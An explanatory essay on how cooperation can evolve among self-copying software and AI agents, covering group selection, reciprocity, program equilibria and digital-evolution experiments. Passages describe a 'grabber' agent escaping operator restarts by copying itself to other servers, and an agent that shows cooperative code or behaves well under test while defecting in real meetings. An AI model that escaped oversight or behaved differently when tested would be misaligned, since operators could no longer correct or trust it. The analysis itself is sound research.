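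Bodies still hold together well enough to reproduce. Biologists call it a transition in individuality when separately reproducing units become parts of a larger one, as single cells did in animals and insects did in colonies. Rainey argues that the surroundings can start such a transition before the group has any machinery of its own. In his example, bacteria in a pond form mats around reeds, and each mat grows from a single cell. When a mat collapses, a cell from another mat can colonise the empty reed. Fast-growing cells that build short-lived mats do well for a while, but over longer periods they lose out to slower cells whose mats survive to found new ones.

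Rainey also reports an experiment with two strains of bacteria that differed only in the colour of a fluorescent protein. The green strain grew faster than the red. The experimenters kept 60 mixed communities in separate wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 and used two samples of about 100 cells from each to start the next 60. When they chose communities at random, green had taken over every one after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to an even mix, both strains persisted. Neither colour helped the group, so this was not a test of cooperation, but it shows that selection among groups can stop a type from taking over even when it outgrows its rivals within each group.

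An operator can get a similar effect by regularly restarting a cluster from one saved agent, as Shulman proposed for emulations. Suppose one sharer in 1,000 turns into a grabber, and grabbers leave 1.2 times as many copies as sharers each week. Without restarts, grabbers make up half the cluster after about 38 weeks. If the operator restarts the cluster every ten weeks, and one agent in 1,000 turns into a grabber immediately after each restart, grabbers never exceed about 0.6% of the cluster.

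Restarting works only on agents that cannot leave. A tumour normally dies with its host, but *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) discusses cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that spread from one animal to another and have become long-lived lineages of their own. A grabber that copied itself to another company's servers would also escape the restart.

Animals and insect colonies also restrict which members can reproduce. Most body cells cannot found a new animal, and most workers in a bee colony leave reproduction to the queen. A group of agents could do the same by letting only one protected process make copies. Rainey expects that AI lineages able to copy themselves might need policing, sanctions or partner choice to keep their interests aligned with those of human partners. He also notes that the parts have lost autonomy in every known transition.

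Rainey thinks human groups are very unlikely to merge into units like beehives, partly because their members differ genetically and have strong incentives to break group norms that require sacrifice. Exact copies lack these genetic differences at the start, so groups of them may be able to merge more fully, though the copies can still acquire different memories, prompts and interests later.

### Aggression towards outsiders

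In Alger and Weibull's model, agents that can recognise which group a partner belongs to treat outsiders differently from groupmates. Suppose groups have 100 members and a new disposition appears in one group, affecting 40 members on average. A member with that disposition shares it with 39 of its 99 groupmates, so the stable κ within groups is 39/99, or about 0.39. Between groups it is zero, because the new disposition has not reached any other group.

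With b = 3 and c = 1, these agents cooperate with members of their own group and defect against everyone else. With a prize of 10 and an injury penalty of 20, they play Hawk 22% of the time inside the group and 50% of the time outside it. Choi and Bowles's parochial altruists also combined cooperation within the group with hostility toward outsiders, but in their model this depended on war between groups.

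Willingness to sacrifice copies could make a group more dangerous to its rivals. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. A first strike would destroy the other side completely, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Attackers who care about their own survival would have a strong reason not to strike, because each would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace the lost copies once it had built new hardware from the spoils of war. The surviving tenth would need fewer than four doublings to restore its numbers, so the threat of retaliation would deter the superorganism much less.

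## Can unrelated agents keep cooperating?

When agents from different lineages meet at random, assortment can't sustain cooperation. They may still have a reason to cooperate if defecting now means they lose help later, either from the same partner or from others who hear about it. Because they are software, they may also be able to read each other's programs before deciding what to do.

### Meeting the same partner again

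Around 1980, the American political scientist Robert Axelrod asked researchers to submit programs for a tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Biologists call this kind of cooperation direct reciprocity. Axelrod published the results and ran a second, larger tournament. Tit-for-tat won again, even though the other entrants knew it had won the first.

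Whether tit-for-tat can resist defectors depends on w, the chance that two partners play another round. A match lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, so two tit-for-tat agents earn (b − c)/(1 − w) each. An agent that always defects gets b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat does better when (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to

w > c/b

Suppose cooperating gives the partner b = 3 and takes c = 1 from the agent that cooperates. For tit-for-tat agents to do better with each other than a defector does with them, the chance of another round, w, must exceed 1/3. The threshold is the same against an agent that alternates between defecting and cooperating. At w = 0.9, matches last ten rounds on average, and a tit-for-tat agent earns 20 from another tit-for-tat agent, while a defector would earn 3.

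A lone tit-for-tat agent among defectors still loses, because it gives away 1 in the first round of every match. If a fraction x of the population plays tit-for-tat and the rest defect, tit-for-tat earns 20x − (1 − x) and defection earns 3x. Tit-for-tat is ahead once x exceeds 1/18, or about 6%. With a little assortment, it can spread even when it is rarer than this. It needs an r above 1/21, whereas agents that always cooperate need an r above 1/3.

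### How tit-for-tat loses its hold

Tit-for-tat is not an ESS, because it has no advantage over agents that always cooperate. Both strategies earn 20 whether their partner plays tit-for-tat or always cooperates, so they tie on both conditions in the definition of an ESS. The share of unconditional cooperators can therefore drift up or down by chance.

Drift can let defectors in by increasing the share of unconditional cooperators. A defector earns 3 from each tit-for-tat partner but 30 from each unconditional cooperator. If unconditional cooperators make up a fraction y of the population, a rare defector averages 3 + 27y, which exceeds the 20 that cooperators earn from each other once y passes 63%. With shorter matches, at w = 0.5, that threshold falls to a third. The defectors drive out the unconditional cooperators first. Cooperation recovers if tit-for-tat agents still make up more than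 1 in 18 of the population by then, and otherwise collapses.

An agent that plays tit-for-tat also needs memory or tokens to keep a record of each partner. If 2% of agents are defectors, an unconditional cooperator loses 10 to each one it meets and a tit-for-tat agent loses 1, so tit-for-tat is ahead by 0.18 per match on average. If record-keeping reduces its payoff by more than that, selection will favour unconditional cooperators. Tit-for-tat therefore lasts in a cooperative population only while there are enough defectors to make record-keeping worthwhile.

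Tit-for-tat is also vulnerable to mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat agents defects by accident, they take turns defecting, and each gets an average payoff of 1 per round instead of 2 until another mistake or the end of the match. Versions that sometimes forgive a defection can break this cycle. Large anonymous groups are a harder problem. In the games that Willis and colleagues studied, agents saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they could not retaliate against only the defectors.

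### Reputation

Agents that never meet again can still reward and punish each other if they have access to records of past behaviour. Suppose that every agent helps its partner unless it knows that the partner is a defector, and that it finds this out with probability q. The agents that follow this rule earn b − c from one another, and a lone defector earns b(1 − q). Defection doesn't pay if

q > c/b

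Agents can use records of past behaviour to decide whom to help, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. With b = 3 and c = 1, this can sustain cooperation only if agents recognise defectors more than a third of the time. The records must also show whom an agent refused to help, because an agent that refuses a known defector may otherwise look like a defector itself. Unconditional cooperators can still spread by drift, as they can with tit-for-tat.

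### What happens when identities are cheap

Reciprocity and reputation depend on partners recognising an agent that has defected before. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when people on the internet can easily change their names. An agent's owner can also get a new name by registering a fresh copy.

In their model, players meet at random in each period for a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. After each period, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players. Everyone can see what each name has done, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from an old player with a new name. If names are permanent and no more than half the players leave each period, the threat of defection against anyone who broke the rules in the previous period is enough to keep everyone cooperating. The limit of one half is the condition on w again. If names are free,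 a player can defect, change its name and be welcomed as a newcomer.

Players could instead agree to stop cooperating permanently after any defection, but a single mistake or one malicious player would then end cooperation for everyone.

A more robust solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who defect against them some of the time. If 10% of players leave each period, Friedman and Resnick's formula implies that established players must defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. A defector that takes a new name then loses as much as it gained by defecting. An honest newcomer earns slightly less than zero on average in its first period, while an established player earns about 1.06.

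The whole population loses about 5% of the payoff from full cooperation, or 11% if a fifth of the players leave each period. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does substantially better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes and fewer than 30% leave each period.

Distrust of newcomers is likely to do more harm among agents that copy themselves cheaply, because honest agents make copies too. If every running instance has its own identity, partners will at first distrust each new copy of a trusted agent. If copies share the identity of their lineage, partners will trust them immediately, but the owner can then abuse that trust. After building a good record with one agent, the owner could launch 1,000 copies that all defect in the same minute, before any partner has reported the first defection. Partners would need to know how many copies are using an identity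 as well as its record.

An entry fee can replace the dues. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, suppose everyone trusts newcomers. A defector with a new name for every meeting earns 3 each time, and an honest agent earns 2. A fee of more than 1 per name would leave the defector with less than 2 per meeting, while an honest agent would pay only once. Friedman and Resnick point out that this solution has a problem when players value money differently. A fee high enough to deter the rich may keep the poor out.

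They prefer to give each person one lifelong identifier within a given community. Cryptography can keep the issuer from learning which identifier belongs to whom. They compare this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the letter inside. The issuer still has to make sure that no one applies twice. The computer scientists Ford and Strauss, who blame failures of accountability on disposable identities rather than anonymity, proposed checking this by having people attend events in person.

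Software can't attend in person, so a permanent identity would have to belong to the person or firm responsible for an agent. All of the owner's copies would then share one record, which gives the owner a reason to keep them honest. An agent that rented its own servers would have no such owner.

### Programs that read each other

Agents can cooperate without a shared past if they can check each other's programs. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which each player submits a program. Each program receives the other's source code, then cooperates or defects once. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

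Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. When two CliqueBots meet, each compares the other's text with its own, finds no difference and cooperates, so each earns 2. If one player submits a different program, the other player's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched earns at most 0. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even changing a comment in the code ends cooperation.

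FairBot, one of the programs that Barasz and colleagues studied, chooses its move based on what its partner does, not on how the partner's code is written. It searches for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. It therefore cooperates with a program that always cooperates, since the proof is easy to find, and defects against one that always defects, since no such proof exists.

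Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb: if a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. Let S be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code guarantees that if S has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. By Löb's theorem, S therefore has a proof, so both FairBots find it and cooperate. A real program can't search forever, but the result still holds if it checks all proofs up to a large enough length.

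Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which exploits programs that cooperate with everyone. It cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with PrudentBot and would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator would cooperate even with a program that always defects, so PrudentBot defects against it and earns 3.

FairBot passes both checks. To prove that FairBot would defect against a constant defector, PrudentBot must rule out FairBot finding a false proof that the defector cooperates. This requires assuming that ordinary arithmetic contains no contradiction, which arithmetic cannot prove about itself, so PrudentBot uses a slightly stronger system for this check. Whether the two cooperate then depends only on whether they find proofs about each other. Löb's theorem again shows that they do, so both cooperate. Two PrudentBots also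 cooperate with each other.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything about a large neural network's output, so proofs may not work for agents that run on one. Running the other agent's program is more practical, but if two programs each begin by running the other, neither will ever finish. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program called ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without simulating its partner. Otherwise, it simulates how its partner would respond to it and does the same.

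Suppose ε is 10% and two of these programs meet. The first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. At each level, the program has a 10% chance of cooperating without running a simulation. When one does, every program above it copies the move, so the first program cooperates too. The chain has ten levels on average, and about 1% of chains have more than 44. Against a constant defector, the program cooperates 10% of the time and loses 0.1 per meeting on average.

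These programs can also cooperate even when their designs differ. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that an ε-grounded FairBot and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other.

### Which newcomers can get in

The table shows what a rare newcomer earns per meeting when almost everyone else uses the program on the left. The established agents earn 2 from one another, so a newcomer that earns less declines and one that earns exactly 2 can spread by chance. For tit-for-tat, the figures are averages per round over ten-round matches.

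| Established agents | Unconditional cooperator | Defector | Copy with a changed comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 0.3 | 2 |
| CliqueBot | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| ε-grounded FairBot (ε = 10%) | 2 | 0.3 | 2 |

CliqueBot is the only ESS in the table, since every other program earns less against CliqueBot than CliqueBot earns against its own copies. It does well when agents are copied exactly, but it defects against even an improved version of itself. If an operator installs a security update one machine at a time, the updated agents earn nothing from the old ones. If two incompatible versions are already common, the larger group grows at the expense of the smaller. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such agents to a war between cliques.

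FairBot still cooperates with programs that have harmless edits, but unconditional cooperators can spread by drift among FairBots, as they can among tit-for-tat players. Defectors then earn 3 from each unconditional cooperator and nothing from FairBots, so they spread once unconditional cooperators exceed two-thirds of the population. Reading programs can also lower a FairBot's payoff, which helps unconditional cooperators spread faster. If 2% of agents defect, checking partners saves a FairBot only 0.02 per meeting.

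The ε-grounded version has the same payoffs as tit-for-tat because the simulated move takes the place of the partner's previous move, and the 90% chance of a further simulation takes the place of the 90% chance of another round. Defectors can therefore invade at the same point, when unconditional cooperators pass 63%.

PrudentBot keeps unconditional cooperators out by exploiting them. FairBots can still drift in, because PrudentBots cooperate with them, but unconditional cooperators remain at a disadvantage as long as any PrudentBots are left. Drift would therefore have to eliminate the PrudentBots before defectors could invade.

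This protection harms agents that never harm anyone. Barasz and colleagues defend it with the example of a person who has a cold. The virus "cooperates" by not making the person sicker, but nobody would repay it by infecting their friends. This comparison is persuasive for a virus, whose interests most people don't care about, but weaker for a harmless software assistant, whose owner would bear the loss.

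CliqueBots, FairBots and PrudentBots can spread from small numbers more easily than unconditional cooperators. They lose nothing to defectors and earn 2 from their own kind, so even a small group can grow when partners meet at random. Agents with a secret handshake have the same advantage, but a forger can copy their signal and then defect. This doesn't work against a FairBot, because it checks how its partner will behave.

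In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used the same payoffs as here to test a population of eight programs, including constant defectors, unconditional cooperators, a program modelled on tit-for-tat and a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length. Under the replicator equation, every population they simulated from a random starting mix reached full cooperation. FairBot was sometimes the only survivor, but it usually coexisted with the unconditional cooperators and the tit-for-tat program.

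Two of the pairings depend on an unsolved question about the length of proofs. With the opposite answer to the one assumed, 95.9% of the populations still reached full cooperation. But the replicator equation leaves out chance, so these simulations don't show whether the surviving mixtures would later drift to a point where defectors could return.

### Visible and hidden preferences

Economists have found a similar result for agents that act on preferences instead of fixed programs. In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) let agents choose whatever they prefer while selection acts on their actual payoffs. If agents can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other outcome gives the population a higher average payoff. If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which neither agent could raise its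 payoff by changing only its own action. The only Nash equilibrium in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

Suppose some agents prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a partner. When preferences are visible, two such agents can safely cooperate and earn 2 each. They defect against a selfish agent, so it earns 0. When preferences are hidden, the selfish agent looks like everyone else, so its partners cooperate, it earns 3, and its copies spread.

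Dekel and colleagues found that both results mostly hold when visibility or secrecy is slightly imperfect. But even a slight chance of seeing a partner's preferences can make an inefficient outcome unstable, because agents that cooperate when they recognise each other may be able to invade. Alger and Weibull found that partly Kantian preferences could last even when hidden, in a model where agents met their own type more often than by chance. With random meetings, their result also favours pure self-interest.

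### Is the code on display the code that runs?

CliqueBot and FairBot are safe only if the code they read is the code that decides their partner's move. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly reliable exchange of source code is one of the most artificial parts of their model. An owner could publish FairBot's code but run a defector. Each FairBot that met it would prove that the published program cooperates, cooperate in return, and lose 1.

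Suppose both players can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the other player but makes any move they like. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the possible equilibrium outcomes between fixed programs are then exactly those of the original game, as if nobody had shown any code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. Testing an agent from outside doesn't solve the problem if the agent can tell a test from a real meeting, since it can cooperate in the test and defect in the real meeting.

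Hardware can help an agent check what software its partner is running. Some processors can sign a fingerprint of the software they have loaded, which the agent can compare with the fingerprint of the published program. This is enough for a CliqueBot, which only checks whether its partner's program matches its own. But the agent has to trust the maker of the processor, and the fingerprint must cover the partner's prompt and memory as well as its weights, because a change to any of these could turn a sharer into a grabber.

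Even a correct fingerprint describes only one running instance. An owner could have a verified sharer negotiate with the neighbours while an unverified grabber on the next machine takes their slots. To prevent this, the cluster's operator would have to verify every agent that can reach the slots.

Cooperation doesn't always require complete knowledge of a partner. Duclaux and colleagues repeated their simulations with programs that received only partial information about each other. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about a partner's identity that this information removed. They also varied the programs' caution, which was how probable it had to be that a partner deserved cooperation before a program would cooperate.

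When programs required 80% confidence and compared partners by their behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. When programs required only 50% confidence, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, but programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The exact thresholds come from a set of eight short programs, so they are weak evidence of where the threshold would be for real agents.

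### Can language models read a partner's program?

Language models can judge programs without formal proofs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and removed the comments, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

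Such accuracy could be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose agents cooperate whenever they judge their partner to be a cooperator, and are right 88% of the time about both cooperators and defectors. Cooperative agents then earn an average of 1.76 each when they meet, while a defector who meets one earns 0.36. Cooperative agents earn more than defectors as long as their accuracy is above 60%. But nobody wrote the 239 strategies to mislead a reader. Among copied agents, selection would favour defectors whose code looks cooperative, so accuracy would probably fall over time unless the readers also improved.

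In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents write programs for repeated games and revise them after reading their opponent's previous program. Agents instructed to deceive did not substantially outperform their opponents. When the researchers applied the replicator equation to the payoffs from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones.

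The agents' revised programs analysed their opponent's code much less than their first programs did. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple variants of tit-for-tat that responded to the history of play. Those strategies work without access to a partner's code but require the partner to keep the same identity.

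## What has evolved in populations of self-copying programs?

The programs in those games chose their own moves, but someone outside the game decided which ones to copy. In the populations covered in this section, each program copies its own code from one part of a computer's memory to another. Self-copying gives programs new ways to exploit each other, because one program can use, interrupt or overwrite another's attempt to reproduce.

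### Parasites and cheats in Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, described Tierra, a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions. Ray, a biologist, started it with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, which could only copy itself. The ancestor finds the markers at its beginning and end, calculates its length from their positions, reserves a block of memory of that size and copies itself into it one instruction at a time. The offspring then gets its own processor. Once the memory is about 80% full, Tierra starts deleting programs, generally the oldest and those that make the most errors.

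Ray's usual settings flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between 92% and 97% of the ancestor's offspring would be exact copies. One such error can produce a parasite by making the marker at the start of the ancestor's copying routine identical to the marker for the end of the program. A program with this mutation measures itself as 45 instructions long and makes an offspring without the copying routine. That offspring can't reproduce alone, but Tierra lets programs read and run each other's code, though not write in each other's memory. If a complete program is nearby, the offspring finds that program's copying routine and runs it to copy itself.

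The host loses nothing directly, because the parasite runs the borrowed code on its own processor and the host can still use that code. But they compete for memory, and the parasite has only 45 instructions to copy, while the host has 80. Parasites therefore multiply until hosts become scarce and most parasites cannot find a copying routine within reach. Tierra counts these failed searches as errors and deletes the parasites, which lets the hosts recover. When Ray put the ancestor and this parasite together, the cycle repeated indefinitely and neither died out.

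Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then died out. He also found a 51-instruction parasite that could live alongside the same resistant type, although 14 other parasites of that length could not. When a parasite ran the copying routine of a different type of host, the routine kept control and loaded the host's position and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on made copies of the host. Ray called these hosts hyper-parasites, and they drove the ordinary parasites to extinction.

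In populations of close relatives, Ray saw the evolution of what he called sociality. Some programs of 61 instructions could reproduce only next to others like themselves. While copying itself, such a program jumped to a marker at the end of its neighbour, and the processor ran on from there into the program's own beginning. Sharing markers allowed these programs to be 24% shorter than the ancestor. Cheats of only 27 instructions then appeared between the social programs. A cheat caught the processor as it passed from one program to the next and loaded it with the cheat's own position and length, so the social program copied the cheat instead of itself.

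Ray's social programs don't cooperate in the donation game's sense. A program that catches its neighbour's jump gives up almost nothing, since the processor executes no important instruction there. The programs had come to depend on their neighbours, and the cheats exploited this. All the exploiters in Tierra interfered with copying, which always works in the replicator equation and the Moran process.

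Parasites also helped different types coexist. Ray ran 20 types of self-copying program together without mutation, and after 30 million instructions only eight were left. When he repeated the run with one parasite added, 16 types were left, including the parasite. This was a single comparison, but it suggests exploiters can sometimes stop a few successful lineages from crowding out the rest.

### Choosing whom to help in Avida

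Tierra's social programs passed control to whatever came next in memory, so a cheat could exploit them just by being there. Programs that could identify who was receiving their help would be harder to exploit. Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2011) tested this in Avida in *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*. They predicted, from the same theory as Hamilton's rule, that selection should favour helpers that direct their help more accurately at other carriers of the gene for helping.

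Clune and colleagues had several ways of choosing whom to help compete in the same populations. Programs could help their kin, programs with similar code, or any program with a green-beard marker. Kinship is an imperfect guide, because a close relative may have lost the gene for helping through a mutation. As predicted, populations that had been helping their kin stopped doing so once they could sense genetic similarity, and helped similar programs instead, according to MSUToday's *New MSU research sheds light on how we become altruistic*. Biologists would find it hard to run this experiment on animals, because they would have to give a whole population a new sense.

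Selection increased the amount of help that green beards gave, and kept it high, only when a mutation that changed the amount also changed the marker. The donation game shows why. Suppose each helper loses 1 to give 3 to anyone with the marker, and a mutant with the same marker gives half as much and loses half as much. The mutant receives 3 and loses 0.5, so it earns 2.5 while the others earn 2, and it spreads. If the mutant has a different marker, only other mutants help it. Mutants then earn 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 from each other, while the more generous type still earns 2 and outcompetes them.

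Software agents could compare their code far more easily than animals can compare genes. But similar code is a useful sign only if it predicts similar behaviour, and agents with identical weights can behave differently when their prompts differ.

### Copiers that nobody wrote

Tierra and Avida both start with a working copier. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) showed that copiers can also arise from random code. They filled a memory with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes, repeatedly joined two at random, ran the result and split it again. No rule rewarded copying, yet self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. But in another, very simple programming language, copiers never arose, although the researchers could write them by hand.

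Agüera y Arcas and colleagues thought that copiers arose mainly because the programs modified each other. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same Google researchers, revised this explanation using a test that detects a copier before it spreads. The first copier appeared after about 5 million programs on average when programs interacted, but after only about 450,000 when programs were drawn at random with instructions making up half the bytes. Copiers could still take over only through interaction, because a copier spreads by overwriting other programs.

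### A world in which theft wastes energy

Jha and colleagues added a social dilemma to a population of this kind. They started with 16,384 programs of 32 random bytes, written in a modified machine code for the Z80, a 1970s processor. In every round, each program receives 24 units of energy and meets a random partner. The simulation joins the two programs into a 64-byte loop and runs both. Each instruction uses one unit of energy, and a program's chance of running the next instruction equals its share of the pair's energy. Unspent energy carries over to later rounds, up to 255 units.

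A program reproduces by writing its own code over its partner's. At the end of the round, the simulation cuts the loop in half and returns both halves to the population, so the number of programs never changes.

One instruction, STEAL, takes energy from the partner and destroys 20% of it. If a thief takes 16 units, it gains 12.8 and the other 3.2 disappear. An efficient copier uses 11 units to copy itself, so a program that neither steals nor loses anything to theft gains 24 − 11 = 13 units in a round. If each thief steals once, the changes in energy for the program in the left-hand column are:

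| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Does not steal | 13 | 13 − 16 = −3 |
| Steals | 13 + 12.8 = 25.8 | 13 + 12.8 − 16 = 9.8 |

A program gains 12.8 more units by stealing, whatever its partner does. But two thieves gain only 9.8 each, less than the 13 each that two programs gain if neither steals. If only one steals, the thief gains 25.8 and its partner loses 3. Since 25.8 > 13 > 9.8 > −3, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. It is also equivalent to a donation game in which not stealing lowers a program's own payoff by c = 12.8 and raises its partner's by b = 16. If an outside rule copied programs in proportion to these payoffs, then by Hamilton's rule selection would favor not stealing only if r were above 12.8/16, or 0.8. With random partners r is zero, so thieves should take over.

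In runs of 6 million rounds with random partners, theft stayed rare at every steal size that Jha and colleagues tried, and also when programs could set the size themselves.

Jha and colleagues' mutation-free experiment ruled out copying errors as the whole explanation. Over a million rounds, thieves stayed below 20% of the population, and there was much less stealing at a steal size of 32 than at 16. But the experiment didn't directly test whether thieves can invade an established peaceful population, because copiers and thieves both started rare among random code. The thieves also persisted as a minority, which looks more like the stable mixture of Hawks and Doves than an ESS.

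### Why thieves stayed rare

Jha and colleagues first explain the result by waste. Two programs without savings have 48 units between them. A thief that steals 16 units with each of the 11 instructions it needs for copying would use up 1 + 3.2 = 4.2 units each time, or 46.2 in total, and could just finish. At a steal size of 32, it would use up 7.4 units each time and need 81.4, so both programs would run out of energy before it had copied itself. In general, a thief starves if

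2ε < L(1 + (1 − α)δ)

where ε is the energy each program receives, L is the number of instructions needed for copying, α is the share of stolen energy that the thief keeps and δ is the steal size. With the figures above, this happens when δ is above about 16.8.

The formula probably overstates the waste. A program's energy can't fall below zero. If a thief can take only what its partner has, stealing all 24 of the partner's units destroys only 4.8 units. Two thieves can waste more by stealing the same energy back and forth, which would hurt thieves most when they are common.

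Another experiment by Jha and colleagues also counts against starvation as the main explanation. They tried six steal sizes and let thieves keep 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of what they took. By the formula, thieves should never starve at a steal size of 4, and should starve at 64 unless they keep 95%. Yet thieves made up 11% of the population at a steal size of 4 and 30% at 64. The share they kept made little difference, since thieves made up 21% of the population when they kept 25% of the stolen energy and 20% when they kept 95%. Jha and colleagues conclude that wasted energy alone can't sustain cooperation, and that how programs copy themselves must matter too.

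The payoff table leaves out what happens to the partner. When a program overwrites its partner, the new copy inherits the partner's remaining energy. If a thief takes 16 units and then overwrites its victim, the thief gains 12.8 units but its copy starts with 16 fewer, so the lineage loses 3.2. If the partner overwrites the thief instead, the thief's lineage keeps nothing. Stealing therefore helps a lineage only if neither program overwrites the other, or if the stolen energy helps the thief finish copying first.

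Stealing energy can help a program, but only to a limited extent. If both programs have 100 units, a theft of 16 raises the thief's chance of running the next instruction from 50% to about 57%. Savings can matter much more. A program that gains 13 units from each meeting with another peaceful program goes from 24 units to the maximum of 255 in 18 meetings. If it then meets a thief with 24 units, it has a 91% chance of running the first instruction. Jha and colleagues show one meeting in which a thief stole twice and ended up with more energy than its partner. The partner still won, because it had already damaged the thief's code. The thief reached an instruction to halt, and the partner began copying itself over the thief.

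A simpler model by Jha and colleagues isolates the effect of timing. It has 1,000 agents that always cooperate or always defect, meet at random and keep their energy from one round to the next. Two cooperators gain 2 each, and two defectors lose 0.5 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2. After each meeting, one agent's strategy replaces the other's, and an agent's chance of winning equals its share of the pair's energy. The only difference between the versions is when this happens:

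| Order of events | Which type takes over |
|---|---|
| Play, choose the winner by the new energy levels, copy | Defectors |
| Choose the winner by the old energy levels, play, copy | Cooperators |
| Choose the winner by the old energy levels, copy, play | Cooperators |

Suppose a cooperator and a defector both have 10 units. If they play before the simulation chooses a winner, the defector has 13.5 and the cooperator 8, so the defector wins 63% of the time. If the simulation chooses the winner before they play, each wins half the time. The winner's strategy takes both places and the energy in them, so the pair's total gain of 1.5 goes to whichever type wins. The types then differ only in what they gain when paired with their own kind. Two cooperators gain 4 units between them and two defectors lose 1, so cooperators accumulate more energy and win more often in later rounds.

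Jha and colleagues also let agents inherit the order of events along with their strategy. Cooperators took over when two defectors lost energy or broke even. When two defectors gained 1 unit each, cooperators kept a substantial share of the population but did not take over. This last case is closest to the Z80 programs at a steal size of 16, where two thieves that steal once each still gain 9.8, and it fits the persistent minority of thieves. But nobody has shown which order of events the Z80 programs evolved, or why, so the timing explanation is plausible but not established.

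### Neighbours, unequal energy and shared work

In other runs, Jha and colleagues placed the programs on a grid of 128 by 128 sites, where each could meet only its four immediate neighbours. Copies stay close to their originals, which creates assortment. As long as every program received the same amount of energy, stealing was rare with or without the grid. The main difference was that programs on the grid evolved more complex copying routines and had more similar code.

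The grid was essential when the energy supply varied from site to site. Populations with random partners ended up with simple programs that had little energy. On the grid, efficient copiers evolved in the energy-rich areas and later spread to the poor ones. Jha and colleagues say the populations with random partners collapsed, but they measured energy and complexity, so the collapse doesn't by itself show that thieves had taken over.

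Jha and colleagues also tested whether programs would work together to earn energy. Each program received a number and could either add a fixed constant to it (the solo sum) or add its partner's number (the joint sum), which took more instructions. The researchers gave free energy only to programs whose reserves were low. The rewards formed another Prisoner's Dilemma. If both programs solved the joint sum, each earned 144 units, and if both solved their solo sums, each earned 120. If one solved the solo sum and the other the joint sum, the solo solver earned 168 and the joint solver 48.

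The programs largely switched from the solo sum to the joint one, and those that met only their neighbours solved the joint sum more often. Theft increased for a while as the more complex code evolved, and then declined. Defecting was less attractive than the payoffs suggest because a program could hold at most 255 units, so one that already had 111 would be full after gaining either 144 or 168. When the programs had to evolve their own way of exchanging numbers, instead of having easy access to their partner's, joint solutions became much rarer and solo solutions more common.

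### What the result doesn't cover

The programs that Jha and colleagues call cooperative leave other programs' energy alone, but they still reproduce by overwriting other programs' memory whenever they can. An agent that left its neighbours' money alone but replaced their software with its own would count as cooperative by this standard.

Overwriting may also limit theft. When a thief copies itself over its victim, the offspring inherits the victim's place and remaining energy, so the theft leaves the offspring poorer. But few owners would let other people's agents rewrite their own agent's code. If a thief's copies go to a different machine, they lose nothing when the victim is poor. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that many systems restrict access to an agent's internal state, and that their result may not hold in those systems.

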